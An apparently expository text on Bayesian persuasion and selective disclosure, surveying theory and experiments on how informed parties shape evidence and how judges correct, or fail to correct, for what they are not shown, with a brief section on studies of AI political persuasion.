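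The test does change the kind of mistake the court makes, from freeing 30 guilty people to convicting 30 innocent ones. Most legal systems would consider the second outcome much worse, so suppose the court convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor's best test now flags all the guilty defendants and 1 in 21 of the innocent ones, which produces about 33 convictions. In general, his highest possible conviction rate is the prior probability of guilt divided by the threshold, as long as the prior is below the threshold.

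With this stricter rule, about 97 verdicts in 100 are correct. If the court follows the rule because it thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, it still gains nothing by its own standards, since it is again indifferent between convicting and acquitting each person it convicts. But a court that minds both mistakes equally can also gain from advance commitment, because binding itself to the 0.9 rule would raise its correct verdicts from 70 in 100 to about 97.

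### Beliefs must average to the prior

The prosecutor can't make the court more suspicious on average. His test leaves the court at a probability of 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and at 0 in the other 40 per cent, and these average out to where it began:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

This holds for any judge who uses Bayes' rule and knows how the evidence is generated. If he expected the evidence to leave him more convinced on average, he should already be more convinced. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posterior beliefs *Bayes plausible* if it averages to the prior, and they prove that an informed party can produce any such distribution by choosing the right test.

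The prosecutor gains only if the judge's actions don't change in proportion to the judge's beliefs. The prosecutor raises some defendants' probability of guilt to 0.5 by lowering others' to 0, and loses no convictions by doing so because the judge was already going to acquit those others.

To find the best design, let v(p) be the informed party's payoff when the judge's probability is p. Suppose a test leaves the judge at probability p₁ with chance w₁, at p₂ with chance w₂, and so on. The most she can earn from a prior of p₀ is:

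V(p₀) = the maximum of w₁v(p₁) + w₂v(p₂) + …, where w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = p₀

The solution is easiest to see on a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the court's probability of guilt. His payoff is 0 for any probability below 0.5 and 1 from there upwards, so the graph is a single step. If a test leaves the court at one of two probabilities, his average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The best line runs from 0 to the edge of the step at 0.5. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, which is the 60 per cent conviction rate.

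Doing this for every possible prior gives the lowest concave curve that is never below the graph. Economists call this construction *concavification*. The prosecutor's curve rises in a straight line until the prior reaches 0.5 and is flat after that. Designing evidence benefits the informed party exactly when the curve is higher than the graph at the judge's prior.

Designing evidence in advance does not always help the informed party. If buyers pay a seller the quality they expect, the graph of her payoff against their beliefs is a straight line, so every certificate she could design in advance earns her the same on average. An informed party whose graph bulges upwards does best by revealing nothing, and one whose graph sags does best by revealing everything. But many judges have only a few options, such as convicting or acquitting, or renewing a contract or dropping it. Kamenica and Gentzkow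 prove that if the judge has finitely many options, the informed party gains from designing evidence at almost every prior, provided she might learn something she would want him to know.

### Whether anyone can commit like this

The main objection is that people rarely commit themselves so firmly. A prosecutor whose test fails to flag a defendant would like to discard the result and order another test. If the court suspects that he does this, it should give less weight to the tests that do flag a defendant.

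Kamenica and Gentzkow accept that the commitment assumption is strong but argue that it is weaker than it looks. If the court knows which test the prosecutor ran, and he can hide the result but not forge it, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as when he must report it. This is unraveling again, because the court treats a missing result as unfavorable to him. He therefore has to commit to the test's design, but not separately to reporting its result.

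Kamenica and Gentzkow also describe settings where something close to this commitment exists. A school chooses a coarse grading policy before it knows how its students will do. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. A software company offers a limited free trial, and customers see the results for themselves. In the United States, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and prosecutors will volunteer the evidence against the accused anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that this last case fits only if the prosecutor controls what evidence comes to light. The same ruling would make him report an unexpected witness he would rather not have found.

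Even without commitment, the model gives an upper limit on what an informed party can gain, because no other rules of communication let her gain more than full commitment does.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the informed party never wants to gather more information after the best test, but in their model she would have to report whatever she found. Drug companies often have more freedom over what they report. They register some trials with the US Food and Drug Administration before selling a drug and can run others once it is on the market. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, point out that companies sometimes hide or delay the results of these later trials, even though the law requires them to report. They cite a count of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019, of which about 41 per cent met the one-year deadline.

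### Further tests in private

In Dai and colleagues' model, the informed party publicly commits to a first test, and everyone sees its result. She may then run more tests in private and show the judge whichever results she likes. Only she knows the maximum number she can run, which they call her capacity.

Their leading example, in which a judge has three options, can be retold with a drug company and an investor. The investor invests nothing if the probability that the drug works is below 1/3, $2 million if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and $3 million if it is higher. When indifferent between two amounts, the investor chooses the larger. The company wants as much money as possible. Suppose that 20 drugs in 100 work.

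With full commitment, the company's best trial passes every drug that works and half of those that don't. Sixty drugs pass, a third of them work, and the investor puts $2 million into each. The company gets an average of $1.2 million per drug tested, twice the $0.6 million it would get from a trial that showed exactly which drugs work.

Now suppose the company can run a conclusive second study without telling anyone. If the drug works, the company publishes the study and gets $3 million. If not, it hides the study and hopes to keep the $2 million. But an investor who suspects this will treat the lack of a published second study as bad news. The trial had left him believing the drug had exactly a 1/3 chance of working, which is his threshold for investing, so any bad news leads him to invest nothing. The company would have been better off if it had been unable to run the second study.

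The prosecutor doesn't face this temptation. The court already convicts at a probability of 0.5, so proving guilt would gain him nothing. The court is certain of innocence after an unflagged result, and no honest test can change that. Dai and colleagues call a belief *credible* if the informed party couldn't do better by proving any state of the world that the judge still considers possible. Both of the court's beliefs are credible, but the investor's belief of 1/3 is not, because the company would rather prove that the drug works.

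They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the informed party cares only about what the judge does, and that she has a single best design. They find that she loses part of her benefit in every equilibrium if her best design produces at least one belief that isn't credible and the judge is sufficiently uncertain about the informed party's capacity.

The first condition is decisive in monotone settings, where the informed party always prefers higher actions and the judge is more inclined to take them in higher states. If every belief that the best design produces is credible, she can obtain the full benefit in some equilibrium, however uncertain the judge is about her capacity, so the prosecutor can still obtain her 60 per cent. If even one belief isn't credible, then for some range of uncertainty about her capacity, every equilibrium leaves her short of the full benefit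 by at least a fixed amount.

The judge's uncertainty about how many tests she can run matters because, if the number were known, she could prove that she had hidden nothing. For example, if an investor knows that a company can run exactly two more studies, the company can run two uninformative ones and publish both. When the judge knows her capacity, she gets the full benefit of commitment in every equilibrium. When the judge is nearly sure of it, she gets close to that benefit in at least one equilibrium. Even greater doubt doesn't always hurt her. In one of the paper's examples, she gets the full benefit although the judge thinks there is a one-third chance that she has no further tests and a two-thirds chance that she has one.

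Their strongest result doesn't need a monotone setting, but it requires a state that the informed party would strictly prefer to prove rather than induce any belief her best design can produce there. The working drug is such a state, since the trial always leaves the investor's belief at 1/3 when the drug works. The informed party then falls short in every equilibrium once the judge assigns non-negligible probability to enough different capacities.

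The loss can be modest. If the drug company is equally likely to have one further study or none, it earns at most $1.05 million per drug, according to a formula that Dai and colleagues derive, compared with $1.2 million under full commitment. The $150,000 difference is a quarter of the advantage that full commitment gave it over simply revealing the truth. If a further study is very likely but not certain, the company can lose nearly all of that advantage under other thresholds and payoffs.

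These results depend on how the judge may respond to unexpected evidence. Dai and colleagues report that a similar model by Arieli and Stewart (2025) always has an equilibrium with the full benefit. That model uses a looser definition of equilibrium, in which the judge may keep doubting a drug even after unexpected proof that it works, so the company has no reason to produce the proof. Dai and colleagues rule out such doubt, which seems more reasonable for evidence that anyone can check.

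Even so, their theorems show only that the prosecutor can get his 60 per cent. If the court thinks any number of further tests is possible, there is also an equilibrium in which he reveals the truth from the start and gets only the 30 convictions a perfect test would bring.

### What students did with commitment

In laboratory experiments, people use advance commitment roughly as the theory predicts, but less skilfully. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested this with a game much like the prosecutor's. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The judge earns $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly, and the informed party earns $2 if the judge guesses red, whatever the ball's actual colour.

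The informed party first uses sliders to set a public plan for how often she will send each message for each colour. She then learns the colour and may privately change her plan. Her level of commitment is measured by the known probability, 20, 80 or 100 per cent, that the computer uses the original plan rather than her revision.

Fréchette and colleagues recruited 384 undergraduates at New York University. Each played 25 rounds in a fixed role, with a randomly chosen partner and full feedback in each round. In half of the groups, the sender could call a blue ball red. In the others, she could only name the true colour or say nothing, as in the disclosure games. The results come from the last ten rounds.

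Commitment should leave the judge better informed if the informed party can misreport, and worse informed if she can only withhold. If she can misreport and isn't bound by her plan, she will always say "red", and the judge learns nothing. With full commitment, her best plan is to say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, which tells the judge something. If she can only withhold and isn't bound by her plan, unraveling reveals the colour. Full commitment lets her promise to say nothing about red balls and to admit to only half of the blue ones, so the judge no longer treats her silence as bad news. When she is silent, the probability that the ball is red is 1/2, and he guesses red.

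In their 2019 working paper, Fréchette and colleagues report how much information the students passed on. The measure is again informativeness, here the correlation between the true colour and an ideal judge's guess.

| Chance that the plan applies | Can misreport: predicted | Can misreport: observed | Can only withhold: predicted | Can only withhold: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
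| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Both effects went in the predicted direction, and the students departed from their plans much as the theory predicts. With 80 per cent commitment and freedom to misreport, their public plans scored 0.43 and their private revisions 0.02. When they could only withhold information, the plans scored 0.83 and the revisions 0.99.

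Judges allowed for this. When the public plan, if followed, would have made red the more likely colour, judges guessed red after a persuasive message more often if the plan was certain to apply than if it had a 20 per cent chance of applying. The difference was 40 percentage points when the informed party could misreport and 56 when she could only withhold information.

The sizes of the differences fit the predictions less well. Under full commitment, students who could misreport and students who could only withhold should have been equally informative, yet by this measure those who could only withhold passed on more than twice as much information. Dislike of lying can't explain the gap, because it should have made the students who could misreport more informative than predicted, and they were less informative. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that some students were "commitment blind", meaning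 they planned as if they could still change their minds. Such a student calls every ball red if she can misreport and reveals every red ball if she can't. When the researchers compared plans and revisions by the same people, they found a group who behaved like this, though each combination of message rule and commitment level had only about 32 informed parties.

The measure also exaggerates part of the shortfall. It depends on what an ideal judge would guess, so a plan that leaves him 49 per cent sure of red scores zero, even though he has learned a good deal from it. When students with full commitment could misreport, he would on average have put the probability of red at 0.53 for a red ball and 0.23 for a blue one, compared with predictions of 0.50 and 0.25. By the standard of his beliefs, the students passed on slightly more information than the theory predicts, but less of it would have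 changed a decision.

Designing such a plan from scratch is hard, and people seem to do better with help. Fréchette and colleagues describe an experiment by Nguyen (2017) that offered informed parties a short menu of ready-made plans, and many chose the one that worked best given how judges actually responded. In another experiment, by Aristidou and colleagues (2019), the rules of the game fixed part of the plan, and the average choice was close to the theoretical best.

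## Why judges correct too little for what they were not shown

On average, judges in the urn experiment by Farina and colleagues made only part of the correction they should have. This could be because everyone corrected partly, or because some people corrected fully while others took the evidence at face value. The remedy for selection neglect depends on its cause. A reminder may be enough for people who never think about the missing items, but those who think about them and can't work out what they imply need help with the reasoning.

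### Six draws, some of them hidden

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied this with an estimation task at the University of Bonn. A computer draws six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and the participant estimates their average. He first sees one draw and guesses whether the average is above or below 100. A program then shows him more draws, favouring those that agree with his guess. If he guessed high, it shows him every remaining draw above 100, and adds draws below 100 only if needed to bring the number shown up to three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

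In one task the first draw was 150, so most people guessed high, and the program then showed them 110, 150 and 110. Two draws were missing. The program would have shown them if they had been above 100, so each must have been 50, 70 or 90, which makes 70 on average. The best estimate is therefore:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

A participant who simply averages the four numbers on his screen gets 130.

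A control group saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each hidden draw. The other participants could have worked out the 70s for themselves, so any difference between the groups comes from how people treat draws they can't see. The control group's average estimate was 109.8, compared with 119.4 for the other participants.

Enke describes each estimate as a mixture:

estimate = (1 − χ) × correct estimate + χ × average of the visible draws

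plus some random error. Someone with a χ of 0 corrects fully, and someone with a χ of 1 ignores the hidden draws. The average was 0.49 when draws were hidden, which looks like a population that makes half the correction.

Few people consistently corrected partially. For each participant, Enke found the value of χ that fitted the most of their eight estimates. Across three versions of the task, this value was 0 (full correction) or 1 (no correction) for about 60 per cent of people. Only 53 per cent had a stable type, meaning that at least three of their estimates fitted the same value, and 87 per cent of those were at 0 or 1. The less consistent participants also neglected the hidden draws, with an average χ of 0.35, but the amount varied from task to task. The split between full correction and none is therefore clear for about half of the participants.

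The people who ignored the hidden draws don't seem to have been much lazier than the others. Participants who took longer did slightly better, but the relationship was so weak that closing the gap would have taken about four extra minutes per task, when the average was 48 seconds. Practice with feedback didn't help either. One group first did six additional tasks, learning the true average after each, but neglected the hidden draws just as much afterwards. Feedback worked much better in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, perhaps because it lasted 45 rounds.

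### Why the hidden draws don't count

Almost 80 per cent of the participants Enke asked could say what numbers above 100, or below it, would average, so most could do the sums. Enke ran three further tests to find out whether participants had trouble with the logic of selection or just didn't think about the hidden draws.

One version removed selection. Participants had to estimate the average of eight draws after seeing four of them, picked without regard to their guesses. They should have counted each of the other four as 100, the average of all possible draws. If the four they saw averaged 120, the best estimate was 110. Many people still averaged only the draws they could see, and the pattern of neglect was statistically indistinguishable from the original one. People who understood that four draws were missing and were confused only by selection would have got this version right.

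Enke also varied how hard the visible numbers were to work with. In the easy version, every draw was either 70 or 130. In the hard version, draws below 100 were still always 70, but those above could be 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 or 150. In both versions, someone who had guessed high could therefore be sure that any hidden draw was a 70. In one task, he would see 130 four times in the easy version, and 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the hard one. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 units of χ higher in the hard version, even though people spent longer on it. Reducing the number of draws from six to two had a similar effect to making the numbers easier. People who are busy with the visible numbers seem less likely to think about the hidden ones.

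In the last test, the instructions and the screen included a one-line hint to pay attention to the draws that the program didn't show. Average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median fell from 0.50 to 0.10. Enke estimates that the hint closed about half of the original gap between people with hidden draws and the control group. The hint gave no information about what the hidden draws were likely to be, so it must have worked mainly by bringing them to mind. Some people still made mistakes after reading it, and they may have struggled with the reasoning itself.

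These participants knew exactly how the program chose, but the colleague doesn't know how the manager chose the twelve documents in his folder, and nothing there reminds him of the other twenty-eight.

### Hearing one side of a lawsuit

People also neglect missing evidence when they judge legal disputes, where everyone knows that there is another side, so the abstractness of numbers on a screen does not fully explain the mistake. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) asked 137 students to read about six cases and predict how many of 20 jurors had favoured the plaintiff. The jurors were other students who had read both sides and voted individually.

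In one case, a union representative was visiting a drugstore when the manager told him to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. He refused, and the manager had him arrested for trespassing. He sued for false arrest. A background paragraph set out all the facts, including the clause in the union contract that allowed the manager's demand. The plaintiff argued that the store had tolerated such visits for three years and wanted to intimidate him. The store argued that it had the right to enforce the contract.

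Neither side's argument added any facts to the background, so a reader who had seen only one could have guessed most of the other. Brenner and colleagues also told one-sided readers repeatedly that the jurors had seen both sides. The table gives averages over the six cases, with the error converted from proportions into votes. Readers were supposed to give low and high estimates that they were 90 per cent sure the true number lay between, and the range is the gap between the two.

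| What the reader saw | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Width of range | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Background and plaintiff's case | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Background and defendant's case | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Background and both cases | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

People who read only one side leaned towards it. They also gave narrower ranges than people who had read both sides. Their ranges should have been wider, because they had to guess the missing argument as well as the jurors' reaction to it. The difference in width was small but unlikely to be due to chance. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends on how consistent the available information is, and one side's case is more consistent than two cases that contradict each other.

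People who read only the plaintiff's case predicted the jurors' votes less accurately than people who read both sides. Those who read only the defendant's case were as accurate as those who read both, but probably by luck. The jurors gave the plaintiff a little under half of their votes. Every other group overestimated his support, and the defendant's case happened to push its readers towards the right answer.

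One-sided evidence influenced readers most when the two sides were evenly matched. When one side was much stronger, readers seemed to make roughly the same prediction whichever argument they saw. This is unfortunate because people are most likely to want an independent opinion when a dispute is close.

In the first experiment, the people who read both sides had also voted before predicting, so Brenner and colleagues tested 54 other students and found that voting made no difference to the predictions or the ranges. They then replaced the written arguments with videos in which actors playing lawyers spoke for nearly four minutes a side. The 203 students predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff after hearing only his lawyer, 7.7 after hearing only the defendant's, and 9.9 after hearing both. Those who heard only one side again gave narrower ranges. Their predictions were also slightly less accurate,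 but that difference could have been due to chance.

A final experiment gave 149 students one side of each of two cases. Half of them first had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This question cut the gap between readers of the plaintiff's case and readers of the defendant's from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker. So they had mostly failed to consider the other side until someone asked, rather than having a low opinion of it. This fits the effect of Enke's hint.

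Students who answered this question also said afterwards how confident they would have been if they had seen both sides. Sixty per cent expected to be more confident, and 25 per cent expected to be less. In the earlier experiments, however, hearing both sides made people less confident.

### Scepticism that depends on the conclusion

Judges may also avoid an inference because they dislike its conclusion. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, tested this in Berlin with a disclosure game about intelligence. Participants first took a test of 15 visual puzzles. Half then became judges and, in each of ten rounds, guessed a rank from 1 (the best) to 5. For some judges, the rank was their own, determined by comparing their test score with those of four other people. For others, it was a meaningless number.

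The informed party knew the rank, but not what it stood for. She could send any run of consecutive ranks that included the true one, such as "1, 2 or 3". Suppose she earns more when the judge's guess is closer to 1. If the true rank were 1 or 2, she could have left out the 3, so a sceptical judge who receives this message guesses 3. When the rank is his own, guessing 3 means accepting the worst rank in the message.

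Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess from 0 to 1, with 1 for the fully sceptical guess and 0 for the guess at the opposite end of the message. When informed parties wanted judges to guess a rank close to 1, the best rank, judges scored about 0.58 on average if the rank was meaningless but only 0.47 if it was their own. Judges were less sceptical of messages that flattered them.

In other groups, the informed party earned more when the guess was closer to 5, so the sceptical reading was now flattering. Judges averaged 0.64 for a meaningless rank and 0.69 for their own, a difference that could easily be chance. Judges could therefore reason sceptically about their own intelligence, and did so less only when the answer was unpleasant. Those who had solved more puzzles were more sceptical in general.

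These figures come from the working paper, but the version Hagenbach and Saucet published in 2025 reports the same two findings. Judges are less sceptical when scepticism would threaten their view of themselves, and no more sceptical when it would support that view. They therefore give welcome evidence too much weight, beyond the effect of ordinary selection neglect. The colleague may be slower to ask about missing documents if he likes the supplier's sales representative.

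### When weak evidence backfires

Judges sometimes consider how evidence reached them. Suppose a prosecutor calls a single witness, whose evidence is only circumstantial and points weakly towards guilt. A juror may then think the defendant is more likely to be innocent, because a prosecutor with a better witness would have called that witness. Psychologists use the term *weak evidence effect* for cases where evidence in favour of a conclusion makes people believe it less.

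The effect doesn't have to involve any thoughts about the speaker. Fernbach and colleagues (2011), among others, attribute it to biases in how people generate alternative hypotheses. For instance, a weak reason might take up so much of a person's attention that stronger, unmentioned reasons don't come to mind. If so, the weak reason should backfire even if the judge came across it himself.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, argue that the juror's kind of reasoning also plays a part. Their explanation leads to the distinct prediction that weak evidence should backfire only for judges who expect the informed party to show her strongest evidence. They tested this with a game in which two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wants the judge to think the average length is above five inches,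 and the other wants him to think it is below. Each must show him exactly one stick.

The 723 participants first put themselves in the contestants' place and said which sticks each would show. Then they acted as judges, moving a slider between 0 ("definitely shorter") and 100 ("definitely longer"). A six-inch stick is weak evidence for the contestant who wants a long average, and a four-inch stick is equally weak for her opponent. About two-thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick, and they counted weak evidence against the contestant who showed it. Their average was 34.7, on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour that contestant. The other participants averaged 50.1.

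People in the first of these groups corrected in the right direction, but apparently by much too little. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine. A judge who treats a six-inch stick as randomly chosen should put the probability of an average above five inches at about 0.54. If the contestant always shows her longest stick, none of the others can be longer than six inches. Only 126 of the 4,651 possible sets of lengths then have an average above five, so the probability is about 0.03. The slider didn't strictly measure probability, and a cautious judge might allow for a contestant who chooses badly. Even so, 34.7 is closer to the answer for a randomly chosen stick than to the fully corrected answer.

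Barnett and colleagues' model describes this partial correction with a number, β. The judge assumes that a contestant's chance of showing a stick is proportional to how strongly it would convince a literal-minded judge, raised to the power β. If β is 0, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she always shows her strongest stick. A β of 2.26 fitted the answers best. At that value, if all lengths are equally likely, the judge expects a contestant holding both a nine-inch and a six-inch stick to be only about twice as likely to show the longer one.

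The study only partly settles which explanation is right. Barnett and colleagues compared their model with others in which people adjust from a reference point, such as a minimum strength that they expect evidence to have. Their model fitted better only when it used what each participant had said about the contestants, and the improvement was small compared with the reported uncertainty in the scores. They didn't test it against Fernbach's explanation, which they think could also be true. They also measured people's expectations instead of changing them, so participants who expected weaker sticks may have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they made.

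These judges may have noticed selection when so many of Enke's participants didn't because they had just spent time choosing sticks on the contestants' behalf. That probably worked as a reminder, like the question about the other side's arguments. Barnett and colleagues say they aren't claiming people reason like this spontaneously.

### When too many reasons look suspicious

A judge can also learn something when an informed party says more than she needs to. If someone gives four reasons for ordering a takeaway, her friend may wonder why she thought it needed defending. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *The lady doth protest too much!*, explain this by the effort it takes to give reasons. A speaker who expects agreement can save herself that effort, so a long justification suggests she expected an objection. The listener may then suspect there is a good objection he hasn't thought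 of.

Sixty people read text-message conversations in which one character told a friend about something she had done, giving either four good reasons for it or none. Some actions were trivial, and others were serious decisions such as moving to a new flat. Participants rated how favourably the sender had expected her friend to view the action, and how favourably the friend would view it now.

Giving reasons made participants think that the speaker had expected a less favourable reaction, but only when the action was trivial, not when the decision was serious. Reasons improved ratings of the friend's final opinion for serious decisions and made no clear difference for trivial ones. Pulapura and colleagues suggest that suspicion may have cancelled out the strength of the reasons in the trivial cases. But they never found that giving reasons clearly lowered the final rating, and reasons for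 a trivial choice might have little effect even without suspicion.

The participants were also judging how a fictional friend would react, which may be easier than noticing the same thing about a message addressed to themselves. In the serious conversations, the friend had asked about the decision, while in the trivial ones the reasons were unprompted. The study therefore doesn't show whether the importance of the decision or the friend's question made the reasons seem normal.

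### When the judge doesn't know the reporting rule

A judge who is reminded that evidence is missing knows he should correct for it, but the right size of the correction depends on how the speaker chose what to report, which he often has to guess. For example, when a speaker reported only three of ten coin flips, all heads, the probability that the coin was biased towards heads was 0.89 if she had picked those flips in advance and 0.59 if she had looked through the results for three heads.

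Suppose the judge considers these two rules equally likely. It is tempting to split the difference and say 0.74, but that is too high. A speaker who picks her flips in advance will rarely have three heads to report, while one who goes looking for them usually will. The judge has to weight each rule by how often it would lead to such a report:

heads-biased coin: ½ × 0.296 + ½ × 0.997 ≈ 0.646

tails-biased coin: ½ × 0.037 + ½ × 0.701 ≈ 0.369

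The probability of a heads-biased coin is 0.646/(0.646 + 0.369), or about 0.64. The report has also raised the probability that the speaker went looking for heads, from 50 per cent to about 84 per cent. Likewise, if all twelve documents in the colleague's folder are favourable, that is some evidence that the supplier is good and some evidence that the manager chose them for being favourable. Even if the judge thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the speaker went looking for heads, his answer should fall from 0.89 to 0.78.

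True evidence for a conclusion can make a rational judge believe it less. Suppose a speaker sees ten coin flips and reports three heads. If she reports every head she sees, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability that the coin is heads-biased is 0.06. A judge who thinks this rule is twice as likely as her picking three flips in advance should fall from 0.50 to 0.37 when he hears the report. Another judge, who is sure that she picked them in advance, should rise from 0.50 to 0.89. Both reason correctly from the same true report, but one of them is wrong about how she chose what to report.

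A complete Bayesian treatment would consider every possible disclosure rule, and there are far too many. For ten coin flips, there are 2⁵¹²⁰ rules, a number with more than 1,500 digits, even counting only deterministic rules that report some, all or none of the heads. In practice, a judge has to choose a few plausible rules and hope that the real one resembles one of them. Informed parties can also adapt to his guesses. Barnett and colleagues point out that a speaker who expects suspicion may hold back her strongest argument to seem neutral.

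Since nobody can check every disclosure rule, a judge can always think of one that would make a piece of evidence worthless. But a judge who assumes the worst of every informed party will throw away real information, as he would have with the less selective students in the urn experiment.

A judge does worse if he allows for selective reporting only when he dislikes the conclusion. Suppose one speaker searches a set of ten flips for three heads and reports them, and another searches a separate set of ten flips of the same coin for three tails. The two reports cancel out, so a judge who began at 0.50 should stay there. But suppose he hopes that the coin favours heads. He takes the heads at face value, which gives odds of 8:1, and heavily discounts the tails because the speaker went looking for them, which gives odds of only 1.42:1 the other way. He ends up at 0.85. After three such balanced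 pairs of reports, he would be more than 99 per cent sure that the coin favours heads.

The judges in Hagenbach and Saucet's experiment were too lenient towards messages that flattered them, but they weren't significantly more suspicious of unflattering messages than of neutral ones. A judge who discounts unwelcome evidence correctly will still lean too far towards the conclusion he wants if he discounts welcome evidence too little.

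## How added context can raise confidence without improving judgement

The manager may decide that twelve documents are too few to be fair to her colleague, and add the supplier's company history, a year of price comparisons and a fuller account of the port strike. All of this is true, and some of it is useful. Her colleague now knows more and will probably feel surer of his verdict, but he may be only slightly more likely to be right. If his confidence rises much more than his accuracy, he would have been better off with the original twelve documents.

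### Right more often, but worse calibrated

The Brier score from the prosecutor example (the average squared error, where lower is better) can put a number on this, if we count each verdict as 1 when the judge is right and 0 when he is wrong. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. A judge who is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores:

0.60 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.40 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

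After reading the extra material he is right 65 per cent of the time, but he now says he is 90 per cent confident:

0.65 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.35 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.29

He makes fewer mistakes than before, but his score is worse than it was, and worse than if he had said 50 per cent every time. If he had raised his confidence only to 65 per cent, he would have scored 0.23. The context was useful, but he lost its benefit by becoming too confident.

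When a judge states the same confidence every time, his score splits into two parts:

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The score for a person's judgements has two parts. One is a penalty for poor calibration, and the other shrinks as the person's accuracy rises above one half. Added context makes the score worse when it increases the calibration penalty by more than it reduces the other part.

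The practical damage comes from what he does next. At 60 per cent, the colleague might ring the warehouse before deciding. At 90 per cent, he signs the renewal and argues for it in the next meeting. This settled readiness to act on a conclusion and defend it is *commitment*. (An informed party's advance commitment to a reporting rule is a separate matter.)

### More facts to go on

In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave fellow psychologists increasing amounts of information about a patient's life. They grew more confident in their diagnoses without a matching gain in accuracy (recounted in Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*).

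*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three later studies with the same result. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of them in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). Experts on college football predicted the winners of games without knowing which teams were playing. They first saw six measures of each team's performance, such as average yards gained, then made a prediction and said how confident they were. They repeated this with six more measures at a time until they had seen thirty. Their accuracy rose from about 63 to 67 per cent, and their confidence from about 68 to 79 per cent.

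If each expert had stated the average confidence for every game, the Brier score would have been about 0.236 with either six or thirty measures, because the small gain in accuracy would have offset the larger gain in confidence. Real experts vary their confidence from game to game, so their actual scores would differ somewhat.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for how poorly they handle a large amount of information. Markman adds that a longer list gives them more freedom to pick items that fit what they already think. Overlap between the items could also raise confidence without improving accuracy. Suppose one statistic makes a win 60 per cent likely, which is odds of 3:2, and two more statistics restate it. Someone who treats all three as separate evidence multiplies the odds to 27:8 and says he is 77 per cent sure, but he is still right 60 per cent of the time.

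Collins's *Additional information* summarises another prediction study, in which people saw between 5 and 40 variables. Their accuracy stayed at 17 per cent while their confidence rose from 19 per cent to over 30 per cent. Extra facts can even make judgements worse. In *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007), basketball fans who bet real money on games earned less if they knew the teams' names, but still believed that the names helped. Similar concerns have led to proposals to limit what forensic examiners learn about a case.

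*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations in which AI systems tried to change people's political attitudes. The researchers assigned the systems' instructions at random, then compared the number of checkable claims each set of instructions produced with people's attitudes afterwards. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation, but instructions that produce more claims may also change a system's tone or the structure of its arguments.

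In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers limited how much the AI could put into a conversation, and its persuasiveness fell to the human level. The density of its claims statistically accounted for much of its advantage over expert human persuaders. Humans who made more claims were also more persuasive, so people can use the same technique, though machines can supply far more material.

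Both studies measured how far people's attitudes moved, not whether they ended up nearer the truth. A checkable claim can be false, which is one reason Hackenburg and colleagues scored accuracy separately from density. But a listener who hears a dozen specific claims in a few minutes can rarely check them, and may count them all as support. Pulapura and colleagues found that people were suspicious of unneeded reasons. A long list of political claims may arouse the same suspicion, but it doesn't seem to be enough to cancel the claims' effect.

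### Evidence in the order of a story

Nobody can keep a hundred facts in mind at once, so anyone judging them has to summarise. When the facts concern what people did, the summary tends to be a story. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the *story model* of jury decisions, in which jurors combine the evidence with their general knowledge to build a story of what happened. They then reach a verdict from that story instead of going back to the evidence.

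OnFiction's *Juries and stories* (2011) describes an early experiment in which people read 119 statements from the real trial of a man called Johnson, who had killed a man called Caldwell, and gave a verdict. They then took an unexpected memory test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more of the statements that were part of the prosecution's story. They also falsely remembered more statements that the story implied but that had never been in the evidence. People who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story.

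This doesn't prove that the stories caused the verdicts, since people might have decided first and made up a story to justify it. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, tested this by changing how easy each story was to construct. They played 130 students a recorded summary of the same trial, with fifty statements for the prosecution followed by fifty for the defence. The students had to choose between murder and not guilty. Each side's statements came either in the order the events had happened or in the order witnesses had described them at the trial. The table shows how many students chose murder.

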